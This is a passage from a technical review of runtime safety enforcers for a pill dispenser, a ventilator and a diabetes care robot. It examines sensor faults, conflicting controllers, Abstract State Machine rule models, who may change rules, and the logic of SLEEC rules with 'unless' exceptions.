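Suppose the smartwatch reports a normal glucose level when the real level is dangerously low. The enforcer then orders the robot to tell a patient who urgently needs sugar that it isn't time to eat. The enforcer evaluates its rules correctly for the data it received, so nothing in its own logs will look unusual.

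SLEEC@run.time gets its readings through the robot's own perception, so a faulty sensor gives both the robot and the enforcer wrong data. A second, independent sensor would help, as would a check for impossible readings, such as a glucose level that halves in a second. The ventilator has a similar weakness. It has an enforcer partly because its controller may fail to detect that a patient has stopped breathing, but the enforcer gets the breathing phase from the ventilator's software. If the fault that affects the controller also corrupts this value, the enforcer will fail to detect the emergency too.

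If signals from the ventilator's probes stop arriving, RSE's design puts the ventilator into a safe mode. The inlet valve closes, the outlet valve opens, and the patient can breathe through two relief valves. This is sensible for patients who can breathe unaided. For a patient who can't start a breath, it is safe only if there is an alarm and a nurse close enough to help quickly.

Bonfanti and colleagues don't specify whether the enforcer or the ventilator makes this switch. This matters if the link between them fails, because the enforcer can't send the command for safe mode over a broken link. The ventilator would have to detect the lost connection and change mode by itself. But then a loose cable could stop a ventilator that was working properly, and leave the patient worse off than with no enforcer. I expect most clinicians would prefer that a ventilator with a loose cable keep running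 and sound an alarm.

In RSE, a lost reading interrupts normal ventilation, but a late decision does not. If the rule model runs longer than a configured limit, the enforcer ends that round without applying a correction, so it never blocks the system indefinitely.

A command may have no effect because a wheel has jammed or the controller has crashed. De Sanctis and colleagues list a robot's failure to fulfil its obligations as one way a system can end up in an unacceptable state that it can't recover from.

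Boito and colleagues' first planned loop has the same dependence. It monitors a job on a supercomputer and, if the job is going to run out of time, requests an extension from the scheduler, the software that allocates machine time. The scheduler may refuse or grant less than the loop requested. Boito and colleagues point out that the loop needs to know the scheduler's response, or it will wrongly assess whether its plan worked.

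An enforcer can use its probes to check for a command's result and try something else if the result doesn't appear. For example, one of the care robot's rules gives it five minutes to gently wake a patient who is asleep at mealtime, and requires it to alert the nurse if that fails. The prototype on the humanoid robot doesn't yet implement such time limits. If the robot also has to deliver the alert, a single crash can stop both the action and the alert, so the alert needs a separate route.

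### Waiting for a quiescent state

Even a working behaviour manager can't always switch tasks the moment an obligation arrives. De Sanctis and colleagues require the robot to be in a quiescent state first, a stable configuration in which it can safely change behaviour. Suppose the robot is lowering a bowl of hot soup onto one patient's table when another patient's glucose falls. The second patient needs a correction immediately, but the robot can't safely let go of the bowl yet.

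The idea of quiescence comes from research on changing software while it runs, and later work traces it to Kramer and Magee's *The evolving philosophers problem* (1990). In MORPH's drone, for example, software can safely remove the infra-red camera component when no other component is connected to it and it isn't processing an image. Neamtiu and Hicks's *Safe and Timely Dynamic Updates for Multi-threaded Programs* (2009) describes a tension between safety and timeliness. An update to a program with several threads (activities running side by side) may have to wait until every thread reaches a safe point. Hayden, Saur and colleagues report in *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs* that several researchers have warned this can delay an update too long, or even forever.

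One response is to require less than full quiescence. In *Tranquility*, Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues (2007) argued that quiescence was stricter than necessary and disrupted the application, and they proposed a weaker condition that programs reach more easily. *A Safe Stopping Protocol to Enable Reliable Reconfiguration for Component-Based Distributed Systems* argues that the weaker condition depends on restrictive assumptions. These proposals can shorten a wait inside a program, but not the time a robot needs to finish a physical action, such as putting down a bowl of soup.

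Software can also avoid the wait by running the old and new versions of a component together until the old one finishes its work. *Autonomous Reconfiguration Procedures for EJB-based Enterprise Applications* describes this for business software and notes that the two versions must be able to run concurrently. A robot with one pair of arms can't do two physical tasks that way. The paper also includes a strategy called Flash, which doesn't always keep the application consistent but is suitable for changing parameters. Some corrections only change a parameter. For example, a robot can lower its speaking volume whatever its arms are doing.

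For physical tasks, the most useful approach is to bring the system to a quiescent state deliberately. When the gripper on MORPH's drone breaks, the drone has to switch to examining samples with an infra-red camera, but its arm is in the way. Folding the arm in the air is risky, so the drone lands in a safe place and folds the arm before changing its configuration. Similarly, the care robot could put the bowl on the nearest flat surface instead of finishing the meal delivery.

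The safety margin has to include the time a busy robot needs before it can act. If the robot may need 40 seconds to free its arms, a rule about falling glucose has to trigger at least 40 seconds earlier than for an idle robot. De Sanctis and colleagues set no limit on this wait. Without one, nobody can calculate the margin, and an obligation may arrive on time but take effect too late.

### Two controllers, opposite commands

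A correction can also fail because another controller reverses it. RSE's ventilator has a support mode, in which the patient starts each breath and the machine assists, and a controlled mode, in which the machine sets the rhythm. The ventilator's own controller switches from support to controlled mode if the patient doesn't start a breath within a set time, between 10 and 60 seconds. The enforcer has a rule for the same switch. To reduce the work of breathing, it also has a rule that returns the ventilator to support mode when the patient starts three breaths in a row.

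Now take a patient who breathes in short bursts, with the limit set at 20 seconds:

1. In support mode, the patient stops starting breaths. After 20 seconds, the ventilator's controller switches to controlled mode.
2. The patient recovers a little and starts three breaths in a row. The enforcer switches back to support mode.
3. The patient tires and stops again. After another 20 seconds, the controller switches to controlled mode, and the sequence repeats.

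Every command is correct under its own rule, but the patient goes 20 seconds without a breath in each round. Without the enforcer, the ventilator would presumably have stayed in controlled mode after the first pause.

Bonfanti and colleagues report that their case studies contain no conflicting strategies. The enforcer's two rules do not conflict at any single moment, because one applies only in support mode and the other only in controlled mode. But the design-time review checks for rules that conflict over the same part of the model's state, so it could easily miss a conflict that develops over several breaths. RSE switches to a fail-safe configuration when conflicts appear during operation, but here there would be no clash of commands for it to detect.

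Separate enforcers make even simple conflicts hard to find. The care robot's rule model includes a check that the commands to open and close a door are never both active. Suppose a hospital installs one enforcer for privacy and another for room temperature. The first closes the door for a training session, the second opens it because the room is too warm, and the first closes it again. Each enforcer's model contains only its own command, so the check passes in both.

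### Priorities and coordination

The simplest remedy is to rank the controllers. The care robot's behaviour manager does this by putting the enforcer's tasks ahead of the robot's own plans. But the enforcer then takes priority even when it is wrong, for instance because of a false glucose reading.

Ranking the commands doesn't help the ventilator patient unless the priority lasts for some time, because the opposing commands never arrive together. After a pause in breathing, for example, the enforcer could suspend its comfort rule for ten minutes. That would stop the alternation, but a patient who had really recovered would spend those minutes in the less comfortable mode.

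The controllers can also communicate. In Al-Shishtawy and colleagues' storage service, a file manager restores lost copies of files and a storage manager adds space. When a machine fails, the file manager may try to restore files before the storage manager has made room for them. To prevent this, the file manager reports how much space it needs, and the storage manager signals it to proceed or wait. The file manager can override the signal to wait if only one copy of a file is left. An enforcer would need a similar exception for emergencies, and its designers would have to make sure that the other controller doesn't have one.

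Boito and colleagues compare three ways to arrange several loops. Applied to the ventilator, they would work like this:

| Pattern | What sets the ventilator's mode | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Master-worker: several monitors and executors share one planner | The shared planner | Scales poorly to complex systems |
| Coordinated control: complete loops coordinate with one another | Either loop, after coordinating with the other | Indirect interactions can cause instability and side effects |
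| Hierarchical control: loops at different levels work on different time scales | The lower loop, within limits set by the upper one | Dividing control between the levels is difficult |

A shared planner would end the alternation most directly, because it would have the patient's whole recent history and issue every command. But the ventilator's enforcer is partly a backup in case the controller fails, and if the shared planner failed, both would lose it. In a hierarchy, they would keep separate planners, and the enforcer could forbid a return to support mode for ten minutes while leaving everything else to the controller. This would require an effector that accepts limits, but the ventilator's current one accepts only a choice of mode.

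### Separating what each controller changes

Controllers are less likely to conflict if each changes a different part of the system. MORPH separates a drone's configuration (its components and their connections) from its behaviour (the order of its actions). If satellite positioning fails, one part of the software can switch to other sensors while the search plan continues unchanged. The care robot has a similar split between its enforcer and the robot's own adaptation logic.

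The separation breaks down when one change depends on another. If its gripper breaks, MORPH's drone needs a new configuration and a new plan, in the right order, so Braberman and colleagues have the behaviour side request the new configuration when the drone is ready. The care robot's enforcer and planner depend on each other in the same way when an obligation requires the robot to move, because both need the wheels.

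Before connecting an enforcer, designers can list every variable that more than one controller sets, such as the ventilator's mode or the position of the door. The list won't include indirect conflicts. For example, a heating controller and a privacy enforcer may share no variable, but the room still warms when the enforcer closes the door.

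## Safety rules as a model the enforcer runs: a pill dispenser and a ventilator

IBM's manager repaired a missing file by looking up the fault in a table of symptoms that a person had filled in beforehand. An enforcer's knowledge base can hold a runtime model of the system and its rules, which works like a program and is more capable than a table. On each pass round the loop, the enforcer gives the model the latest readings, runs it for one step and gets back a verdict or a correction. RSE and SLEEC@run.time both use an Abstract State Machine (ASM) as this model.

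### How an Abstract State Machine works

A finite state machine has a fixed list of states, such as "red" and "green", and a set of transitions between them. In an ASM, each state can contain any amount of structured data. *The ASMETA Approach to Safety Assurance of Software Systems* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, 2021) describes a state as a set of memory units, each pairing a location with a value. A location is a function name with its arguments. In the pill dispenser's model, redLed(compartment1) is a location, and its value can be ON, OFF or BLINKING.

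A typical transition rule has a guard, which is a condition on the current state, and one or more updates that give locations new values. In each step, the machine checks the rules against the same current state and makes all the resulting updates at once. In Arcaini and colleagues' example of two traffic lights, after both lights have shown Stop for 50 seconds, a rule turns off the second light's Stop signal, turns on its Go signal and records the new phase. Because these updates take effect together, the model never enters a state in which that light shows both signals or neither.

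The model's functions also correspond to the parts of an enforcer. The environment writes the monitored functions, which carry the probe readings. The machine writes the controlled functions, which are its memory, and the out functions, which carry commands to the effectors. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* calls a connection descriptive if changes in the system update the model, and prescriptive if changes in the model alter the system. An enforcer that makes corrections needs both kinds of connection.

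Simultaneous updates can clash if two rules give the same location different values. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues had to prevent this in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, which applies RSE to an AI program that drives a simulated car. One rule makes the car brake if it is too close to the vehicle in front, and another makes it move right if the right-hand lane is free. Both rules set the same output, so the team made their guards mutually exclusive. The lane change takes priority, and the car brakes only if the right-hand lane isn't free.

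This removes the clash, but the model counts the lane as free if the car would have no vehicle in view ahead after moving over. The enforcer receives data only about vehicles in front, so a car approaching from behind in the right-hand lane would not prevent the lane change. The tools can check that the rules are consistent, but a person has to check that "free" means what a driver would expect.

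Other research teams generate the enforcer's code from a formal specification. Bonfanti and colleagues object that generated code can contain errors and is hard to test. RSE therefore runs the formal model itself, using a simulator from ASMETA, a set of tools for writing, checking and running ASMs. *ActivFORMS* (2019) describes a similar approach and its assumptions. What the designers proved about the model holds for the running enforcer only if the engine executes the model correctly and the connections to everything outside it work.

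### Invariants and rollback

RSE's black-box enforcement needs only a verdict from the model. The model produces it using invariants, which are formulas that must be true in every state.

The pill dispenser's invariants concern how someone has filled and programmed it. The types of pill, number of doses and times must match the doctor's prescription, and the schedule must not place two interfering medicines too close together. If an input would break an invariant, the simulator returns the verdict "unsafe" and rolls the model back to its previous safe state. The enforcer then locks the dispenser until a person corrects the problem.

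Rollback returns the model to its previous state but doesn't undo physical actions. It works here because the check comes before the dispenser releases any pills. If the patient had already swallowed a pill, the restored model would not match what had happened.

In one of Bonfanti and colleagues' tests, the prescription set a pill for 06:00 but the dispenser's schedule had it at 05:00. The simulator rejected the step and reported that the third invariant had failed.

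That report doesn't match the published model. The third invariant in the listing only compares the number of scheduled times with the number of prescribed doses, and this medicine has one of each. The fourth compares the times themselves, although the accompanying text describes it as the check for interference. None of the four formulas includes a minimum gap between pills. The text also states the interference rule backwards, requiring the gap to be less than the minimum.

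These are probably slips in preparing the paper, and the software the team ran may well have been correct. But the slips occurred in formulas only a line or two long, and Bonfanti and colleagues recommend ASMs partly because practitioners can easily understand them, so someone other than the author should read the rules before a patient depends on them.

### Rules that produce a correction

Grey-box enforcement has to produce a correction as well as detect the danger. RSE writes each of its enforcement rules in this form:

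If ¬α(*ep*), then if ρ(*ep*), carry out the enforcement plan.

Here *ep* is an event that a probe has reported, and α is a safety assertion, so ¬α(*ep*) means that the event may violate the assertion. The second condition, ρ, expresses enforceability and is true if the enforcer can still steer the system back to the safe region. The plan is a set of updates to the model's out functions, and the enforcer passes these updates to the effectors.

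Designers write the plans in advance, and the enforcer doesn't search for new ones while the system is running. Bonfanti and colleagues chose this approach because a ventilator can't wait for sophisticated planning. The drawback is that the enforcer has no plan for situations its designers didn't foresee.

The form also has no "otherwise" branch. If the assertion may fail and no correction is possible, the rule does nothing, so a designer who wants an alarm in that case has to write a separate rule.

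### A pill taken sixteen minutes late

RSE's dispenser holds two medicines in the published test. Fosamax, a drug for osteoporosis, is due at 06:00, and Moment, an Italian brand of ibuprofen, is due at 12:10 and 19:00. The model counts time in minutes from midnight, so these times are 360, 730 and 1140.

| Time | What the patient does | What the dispenser does | Enforcer's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
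| 06:01 | Nothing yet | Turns on the red light and displays "Take fosamax" | None |
| 06:11 | Opens the compartment | Makes the light blink and asks the patient to close the compartment within 10 minutes | None |
| 06:16 | Closes the compartment | Records the Fosamax as taken, with a delay | Skip the next dose of Moment |

At 06:16, the rule for late pills applies. Its first condition is that the patient took the pill at a different time from the scheduled one. Its second condition compares the gap before each of the next medicines with the minimum separation for that pair:

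(time the next medicine is due) − (time the patient took this one) < minimum separation

The next dose of Moment was due at minute 730 (12:10), and the patient had taken Fosamax at minute 376. The gap was 730 − 376 = 354 minutes, or 5 hours and 54 minutes. This was too short under the safety rules, so the enforcer ordered the dispenser to skip the dose.

Bonfanti and colleagues don't give the minimum separation, but their numbers imply a range. The enforcer intervened over a gap of 354 minutes, so the minimum must be longer than that. The original schedule left 730 − 360 = 370 minutes between the two medicines, so if that schedule was acceptable, the minimum is at most 370. The text below uses a value in this range, six hours (360 minutes), as an illustration, not as medical advice about these drugs.

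With a six-hour minimum, the gap was six minutes too short. The patient could have taken the Fosamax as late as 06:10 without losing the midday dose of Moment. The dispenser waits until 06:20 before it counts a pill as missed, so a patient who takes the Fosamax between 06:11 and 06:20 is within the allowed time but still loses the midday dose.

After 06:20, the rule for missed pills applies instead. The enforcer moves a missed pill to a later time if this leaves enough separation from the next medicines, and otherwise drops it permanently. In this schedule, any time after 06:20 is too close to 12:10, so the enforcer would drop the Fosamax if the patient had not taken it by 06:21. If the patient took it at 06:19, they would lose the painkiller instead.

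### Whether skipping the dose is safe

The dispenser has two safety assertions for its grey-box rules. The first is that patients must take their pills within a certain time window, and the second is that interfering medicines must never overlap. When the enforcer skips a pill to prevent an overlap, it violates the first assertion to protect the second. This may be right for some medicines, but it is a medical judgement, and the rule applies it to every pair.

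The six-minute shortfall leaves the patient without Moment until 19:00, almost seven hours after the dose was due. Under the six-hour minimum, the patient could have taken it safely at 12:16. The dispenser could reschedule the dose with the effectors that the rule for missed pills already uses. The next dose would then follow after 404 minutes rather than 410. The enforcer could check whether that was enough, because the prescription file includes a minimum separation between doses of the same medicine.

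The harm from skipping a dose depends on the drug. A patient who misses a painkiller may be uncomfortable for an afternoon, but missing a drug that prevents seizures could well be more dangerous than taking it six minutes too early. Bonfanti and colleagues offer no clinical evidence for skipping as the general response. They based their safety requirements on case studies in the research literature to which they had contributed.

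A better prescription file would include an instruction for each pair of medicines, such as "delay", "skip" or "ask the pharmacist". The doctor or pharmacist would then make the medical decision in advance, and the enforcer would only apply it.

### The ventilator's settings

RSE's second case is the Mechanical Ventilator Milano, a real device developed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before ventilation starts, the enforcer checks the settings staff entered.

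The apnoea lag is the time the ventilator waits for a new breath before it switches to controlled mode. One invariant keeps this lag between 10 and 60 seconds. Another requires that, in controlled mode, breathing out takes one to four times as long as breathing in. If the machine takes 1.5 seconds to fill the lungs, it must allow between 1.5 and 6 seconds for breathing out.

In the published test, the user sets an apnoea lag above 60 seconds. The model returns "unsafe", and the ventilator will not start until the user corrects the setting. A ventilator that won't start is dangerous for a patient who can't breathe, so the design is reasonable only because the check happens while the user is at the machine entering the settings and can fix the mistake at once.

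### Apnoea and the return to support mode

The enforcer's apnoea rule applies when the ventilator is in support mode and the patient is breathing out. A timer in the model measures how long the expiration lasts. If the timer exceeds the apnoea lag, the rule selects controlled mode and, in the same step, signals the ventilator to adopt it.

In Bonfanti and colleagues' test, the simulated ventilator completes its start-up and self-test and begins in support mode. The patient breathes in, starts to breathe out and doesn't take another breath. After the apnoea lag, the ventilator's software still reports expiration, so the enforcer orders controlled mode. At the next step, the inlet valve opens, the outlet valve closes and the machine delivers a breath.

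For this rule, the designers set the enforceability condition ρ to always true, because a patient in apnoea could die. The enforcer therefore always attempts the switch, but the switch may not help. If the breathing tube is blocked, for instance, the patient gets no air in either mode.

The dispenser's rule doesn't use ρ as defined either. Bonfanti and colleagues identify ρ there with the test for an insufficient gap. When the gap is long enough, the enforcer doesn't intervene because no correction is needed, not because none is possible. In both medical examples, then, ρ is used for something other than its defined purpose, which is to establish whether the enforcer can restore safety.

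The reverse rule treats three patient-triggered breaths in a row as a sign that support mode would suit the patient better. This sign can be wrong, because the ventilator detects a triggered breath from a sudden drop in pressure, which a leak in the tubing could also cause. A patient wrongly kept in controlled mode may be uncomfortable, but if the enforcer wrongly switches a patient who can't breathe to support mode, the patient may go without air for the whole apnoea lag, which can be a minute. The return to support mode should therefore require stronger evidence than the switch away from it, and Bonfanti and colleagues give no reason to think that three breaths are enough.

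### How the designers tested the two enforcers

Bonfanti and colleagues couldn't try their enforcer on the real ventilator, so they ran the ventilator's software on one computer and the enforcer on another, connected over a network. For the dispenser, they simulated the passage of time by typing in the clock readings.

They deliberately put each system into unsafe situations and checked whether the enforcer responded as the rules prescribed. They published step-by-step records of four scenarios: the wrong schedule, the late pill, the excessive apnoea lag and the apnoea. In all four, the enforcer did what its designers intended. The records also include passes in which it correctly made no change, such as the first two in the table above. For the missed pills and the return to support mode, the paper gives execution times but no step-by-step record.

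These tests are good evidence that the software can carry out its rules, but fairly weak evidence about anything else. The people who wrote the rules also chose the scenarios, so they were unlikely to test a situation they had overlooked when writing the rules. Bonfanti and colleagues also checked the models with ASMETA's verification tools, but they don't report the results in the paper. No patients took part, so the tests can't show whether the enforcer would make anyone healthier or safer.

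### Changing the rules while the system runs

Some changes don't require a new rule. The minimum separation between two medicines is in the prescription file, so a doctor can issue a new prescription to change when the enforcer intervenes.

RSE also lets users add, remove or modify invariants through a prototype control panel while the system is running. The simulator makes the change only in a quiescent state, when no enforcement is under way. The model then continues from its current state with the new invariants.

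The control panel doesn't allow a user to add an invariant that the current state violates. Suppose a hospital wants to reduce the longest permitted apnoea lag from 60 seconds to 30 while a ventilator is running with a lag of 45. Staff would have to change the ventilator's setting before they could add the limit. This restriction keeps the model from starting in an unsafe state, but it also makes a new rule harder to add when the system is already breaking it.

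In 2023, RSE did not support changes to grey-box rules during operation. Bonfanti and colleagues called such changes feasible but an open challenge, partly because a new rule may need new probes and effectors. The dispenser's maintainers could have tightened the checks on its schedule while it ran, but they couldn't have replaced "skip the next dose" with "delay the next dose".

Bombarda and colleagues emphasise that designers can revise and redeploy the enforcement model without rebuilding the software around it. De Sanctis and colleagues go further with SLEEC@run.time, which can replace the whole model while the robot is running. Experts revise the written rules, a compiler translates them into an ASM, and the designers check the result with ASMETA's tools. The enforcer's configuration manager then uploads the new model to the server that runs it. The new model can contain different conditions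 and corrective actions, and the rest of the enforcer stays the same.

De Sanctis and colleagues don't discuss what happens to the old model's memory when a whole model is replaced. Losing that memory would be serious for a ventilator. Suppose the apnoea lag is 20 seconds, and someone uploads a new model when the patient has gone 15 seconds without a breath. If the new model starts its timer at zero, the enforcer won't act until the patient has gone 35 seconds without a breath. The new model should either take over the timer's value or wait until the patient has started another breath.

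### When a new rule needs a new sensor

A rule can load correctly and still be useless because no probe supplies the reading it needs. *DYNAMICO* (Villegas, Tamura and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in a design for business software whose goals change while it runs.

The example is an online shop that runs on a cloud provider's computers. The contract at first requires one service to be at least 90 percent efficient, measured as the share of response time spent processing rather than waiting. The customer and the provider then add targets for the number of orders the shop can handle. One target depends on how many people have "liked" a special offer on a social network, and another on whether it is Black Friday or the Christmas season. The original monitoring software collects neither piece of information, so it can't support the new targets.

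DYNAMICO has three feedback loops. One manages the control objectives, another adapts the system to meet them, and the third manages the monitoring. When an objective changes, the first loop passes new reference values to the other two, so the monitoring changes with the objective. A system with only one loop usually keeps its objectives and sensors fixed.

A doctor might add a rule to the pill dispenser that the patient must take Moment with food. The dispenser's six probes report on the schedule, the lights and the pills, but none detects meals. A loop like DYNAMICO's could detect the missing reading and request it. It could install a software sensor automatically in the online shop, but in a patient's kitchen someone would have to fit a device or ask the patient.

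### Who may change a rule

In DYNAMICO, control objectives change when users renegotiate them. This suits a service contract, because the customer and the provider can both judge what they are agreeing to. It is less suitable for safety limits, since a patient who finds the dispenser inconvenient shouldn't be able to negotiate a shorter gap between two medicines that interfere with each other.

RSE lets "system maintainers or supervisors" edit invariants. In SLEEC@run.time, experts write the rules, and an administrator sets the configuration and inspects the logs. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academic experts about their original set of rules, but describe no step for approving a new model before it goes into service.

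Changes to a medical enforcer's rules need approval, and the right person to approve a change depends on what the rule is about. A doctor or pharmacist should decide on the separation between medicines. The manufacturer should set the ventilator's technical limits, subject to any approval the device itself requires. Maintainers could install these changes without having the authority to write them. The managed system should have no access to the upload mechanism, because the enforcer cannot constrain a system that can replace its own rules.

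Stricter rules can cause harm as well as looser ones, so requiring approval only for looser rules is not enough. If a maintainer reduces the maximum apnoea lag from 60 seconds to 20, the ventilator will respond to apnoea sooner, but it will not start when a clinician chooses 30 seconds for a good reason. The hospital could find such problems by first running the new model alongside the old one, with the new model's effectors disconnected, and comparing their decisions.

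## Rules with exceptions: legal and ethical requirements on a care robot

The pill dispenser's rules compare times and doses, and each has one fixed correction. Requirements about how to treat people are harder to write in that form, because the right response depends on the circumstances. A robot should normally do what its user asks, but perhaps not when an undressed user asks it to open the curtains.

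Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, proposed a format for such requirements, the SLEEC rule, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a default response and an ordered list of exceptions. Each exception, or hedge clause, begins with "unless" and replaces the default response with a different obligation. Their main example is for a robot that helps people get dressed:

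- When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them,
- unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot keeps them closed and explains why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens them.

### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues derive such rules in five stages, with a group that should include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and developers. The group first lists the principles that matter for the robot's job, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.

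Next, it matches the principles to things the robot can do, often through a proxy, or practical stand-in, for a principle. For example, following the user's instructions is a proxy for respecting autonomy. The dressing robot understands speech and can move the curtains, so a first rule is to open the curtains on request.

In the third stage, the group looks for ways the rule could do harm and finds that people outside might see the user undressed. In the fourth, it weighs the conflicting principles and puts privacy ahead of autonomy, which leads to the first hedge clause. In the fifth, it labels the rule with the kinds of norm involved, records which principles the rule helps or harms, and checks the new version for further problems. The refusal might badly upset the user, so the group adds the second hedge clause, which gives up some privacy to prevent distress.

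That last choice is debatable. A highly distressed person may not be able to decide well who sees them undressed, and the robot could try calming them or calling a carer first. Townsend and colleagues leave such trade-offs to the people consulted and expect some disagreements to remain. Their method lets others see the trade-off and object to it, but doesn't show that the group chose correctly.

### Nine rules for a rehabilitation centre

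De Sanctis and colleagues applied this method to a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes keep to a strict diet and training programme, and arrived at nine rules. They also extended the format so that a rule can delay an obligation or have a scope, which limits the rule to a certain time or setting. The mealtime scope, for example, runs from 12:30 to 1 p.m. In the table, hypoglycaemia is dangerously low blood sugar, and REM is the stage of sleep with the most vivid dreams.

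| Rule | Trigger and default response | Hedge clauses, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Session start | Patient is ready: greet them in their language and start | Patient cares about privacy: greet, close the door and start. Room is too warm: ask permission to keep the door open. Permission was not asked: do nothing |
| Door open | Robot asked and patient agreed: greet and start | None |
| Door refused | Robot asked, room is too warm and patient refused: alert the nurse and close the door | None |
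| Exercise | Patient is not exercising: show the next exercise after one minute | Fewer repetitions than expected: encourage. Already encouraged: ask the patient for input on the screen. Physical issues from the exercises: announce that the session is suspended and alert the nurse |
| Tiredness | Patient is exercising and complains of being tired: encourage | Patient prefers to exercise in silence: do nothing |
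| Data | Someone asks for the patient's training or medical data: share it | No consent, or person not authorised: refuse and explain |
| Snack | Patient asks for food outside mealtimes: explain why they have to wait | Low glucose: give an approved snack and inform the nurse |
| Not ready to eat | Patient is not ready at mealtime: remind them to eat | Asleep: wake gently within five minutes, otherwise alert the nurse. In REM sleep: let them sleep and inform the nurse. At risk of hypoglycaemia: alert the nurse |
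| Ready to eat | Patient is ready at mealtime: deliver the meal | Wants food outside the diet: explain and deliver the planned meal. Training results allow it, or patient is very distressed: deliver different approved food |

The choice of default matters most when information is missing. Under the data rule, the robot shares a patient's records unless it detects a reason to refuse. If it hasn't established whether a visitor is authorised, it hands over the records because its model doesn't record the visitor as unauthorised. With the opposite default, the robot would refuse until it had confirmed both consent and authorisation. Some refusals would be wrong and a nuisance, but staff could correct them, which they can't do with a disclosure.

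The data rule is also the only one labelled "legal". Townsend and colleagues point out that breaking a social norm may cause embarrassment, whereas breaking a legal one can lead to a lawsuit. The enforcer's runtime model doesn't use the labels and evaluates all nine rules in the same way. A hedge clause added out of kindness could therefore override a legal duty, so a lawyer needs to read the exceptions as well as the default.

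### Four interviews

De Sanctis and colleagues checked the rules by interviewing four academic experts in turn, revising the rules along the way. They asked whether each rule was correct and effective, whether it had the right principles and labels, and whether any rules were missing.

The interviews led to changes in the rules. The first expert proposed the tiredness rule. The third suggested handling the warm room with two additional rules, so that the patient could decide about the door. The experts disagreed about the data rule. One considered the need for consent a legal requirement, while two others believed it protected the patient's autonomy. The team treated it as a legal requirement, which changed the rule's annotations but not what the robot does.

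GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package*, the project's page of supporting material, describes the four as three faculty members and a doctoral student, all in computing. The team chose them partly because they were available and had worked with it before. Each had published on SLEEC-based approaches. People with this background can spot an ambiguous condition or a missing label, but they are less able to judge whether a nurse could cope with the number of alerts or whether patients would want a robot to wake them for lunch.

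Other projects have consulted more widely. The Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* entry, which covers a robot that helps people with mild impairments prepare meals, lists four rule writers. Two had backgrounds in moral psychology, and one of those two also had a background in law. The group included no patient or nurse, whom Townsend and colleagues would want to consult.

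### What "unless" means to the enforcer

Before a machine can apply these rules, someone has to give "unless" an exact meaning. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, worked this out in classical logic. Their example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". The sentence suggests that Ana won't attend if she is in Rome, but the speaker can add that she might join remotely without contradicting it. "φ unless ψ" therefore means only that φ holds if ψ doesn't. The phrase "in which case" supplies the other half:

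φ unless ψ, in which case χ = (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

A rule with several hedge clauses also needs brackets, and Troquard and colleagues place each clause inside the response of the clause before it. Let C₀ be the trigger and O₀ the default obligation, and let C₁, O₁, C₂ and O₂ be the conditions and obligations of two hedge clauses. The rule then becomes:

- If C₀ holds and C₁ doesn't, the obligation is O₀.
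- If C₀ and C₁ hold and C₂ doesn't, the obligation is O₁.
- If C₀, C₁ and C₂ all hold, the obligation is O₂.

De Sanctis and colleagues turned this pattern into a "rule constructor", a template for their Abstract State Machine. Designers fill in the conditions and obligations, and the scope becomes part of the trigger.

Under this reading, a hedge clause counts only if every earlier one holds too. The paper's prose is less clear, because it describes the evaluation as top-down, with the last clause taking priority, which could suggest that the last true exception always takes priority. Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that the brackets could be placed differently, and with that placement the last true exception does always take priority.

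The curtain rule can't show the difference, because its default and its last exception both open the curtains, but the exercise rule can. The table assumes that it is training time and the patient is not exercising.

| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical issues | Obligation under the published template | Obligation if the last true exception won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
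| No | No | Yes | Next exercise | Suspend, alert nurse |
| No | Yes | No | Next exercise | Ask the patient |
| No | Yes | Yes | Next exercise | Suspend, alert nurse |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage | Suspend, alert nurse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient | Ask the patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend, alert nurse | Suspend, alert nurse |

### A patient who finishes the exercise and hurts a knee

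If a patient completes all the expected repetitions but hurts a knee on the last one, the first hedge clause is false because there is no shortfall. The enforcer therefore never evaluates the clause about physical issues, and the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient had stopped early because of the knee, the robot would have encouraged them to continue. The patient has physical issues in four of the table's eight rows, but the rule alerts the nurse in only one.

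This doesn't match the paper's summary of the rule, in which the robot pauses the session and alerts a nurse if the patient has any physical problems during the exercises. De Sanctis and colleagues say they placed the physical check after the encouragement so that the robot would avoid unnecessary interruptions and could distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem. That explains why the robot encourages a patient who stops early, although encouragement is a questionable way to find out whether someone is injured. It doesn't explain why the robot doesn't check a patient who completes the repetitions.

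De Sanctis and colleagues add that severe physical issues belong in the robot's default mission logic, outside the SLEEC rules. This division is sensible in principle, because a robot shouldn't need an ethics rule to respond to a collapse. The robot also receives heart-rate data from the patient's smartwatch, and its listed capabilities include alerting staff to anomalies. But a sore knee, the kind of problem the hedge clause seems to be for, may not be severe or affect the heart rate.

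The mission logic and the enforcer could also conflict. Suppose the mission logic detects the injury and pauses the session. The patient is no longer exercising, which triggers the exercise rule, and the enforcer orders the next exercise. Because the enforcer's orders take priority, the robot may resume the session. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the pause end the training scope or exempt emergency responses from the enforcer's priority.

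### Why reordering the exceptions doesn't help

Trying to fix this by putting the physical check first makes things worse under the published template, because the clause about missing repetitions would then apply only if the patient had physical issues. When patients stopped early, the robot would encourage the injured ones and show the healthy ones the next exercise.

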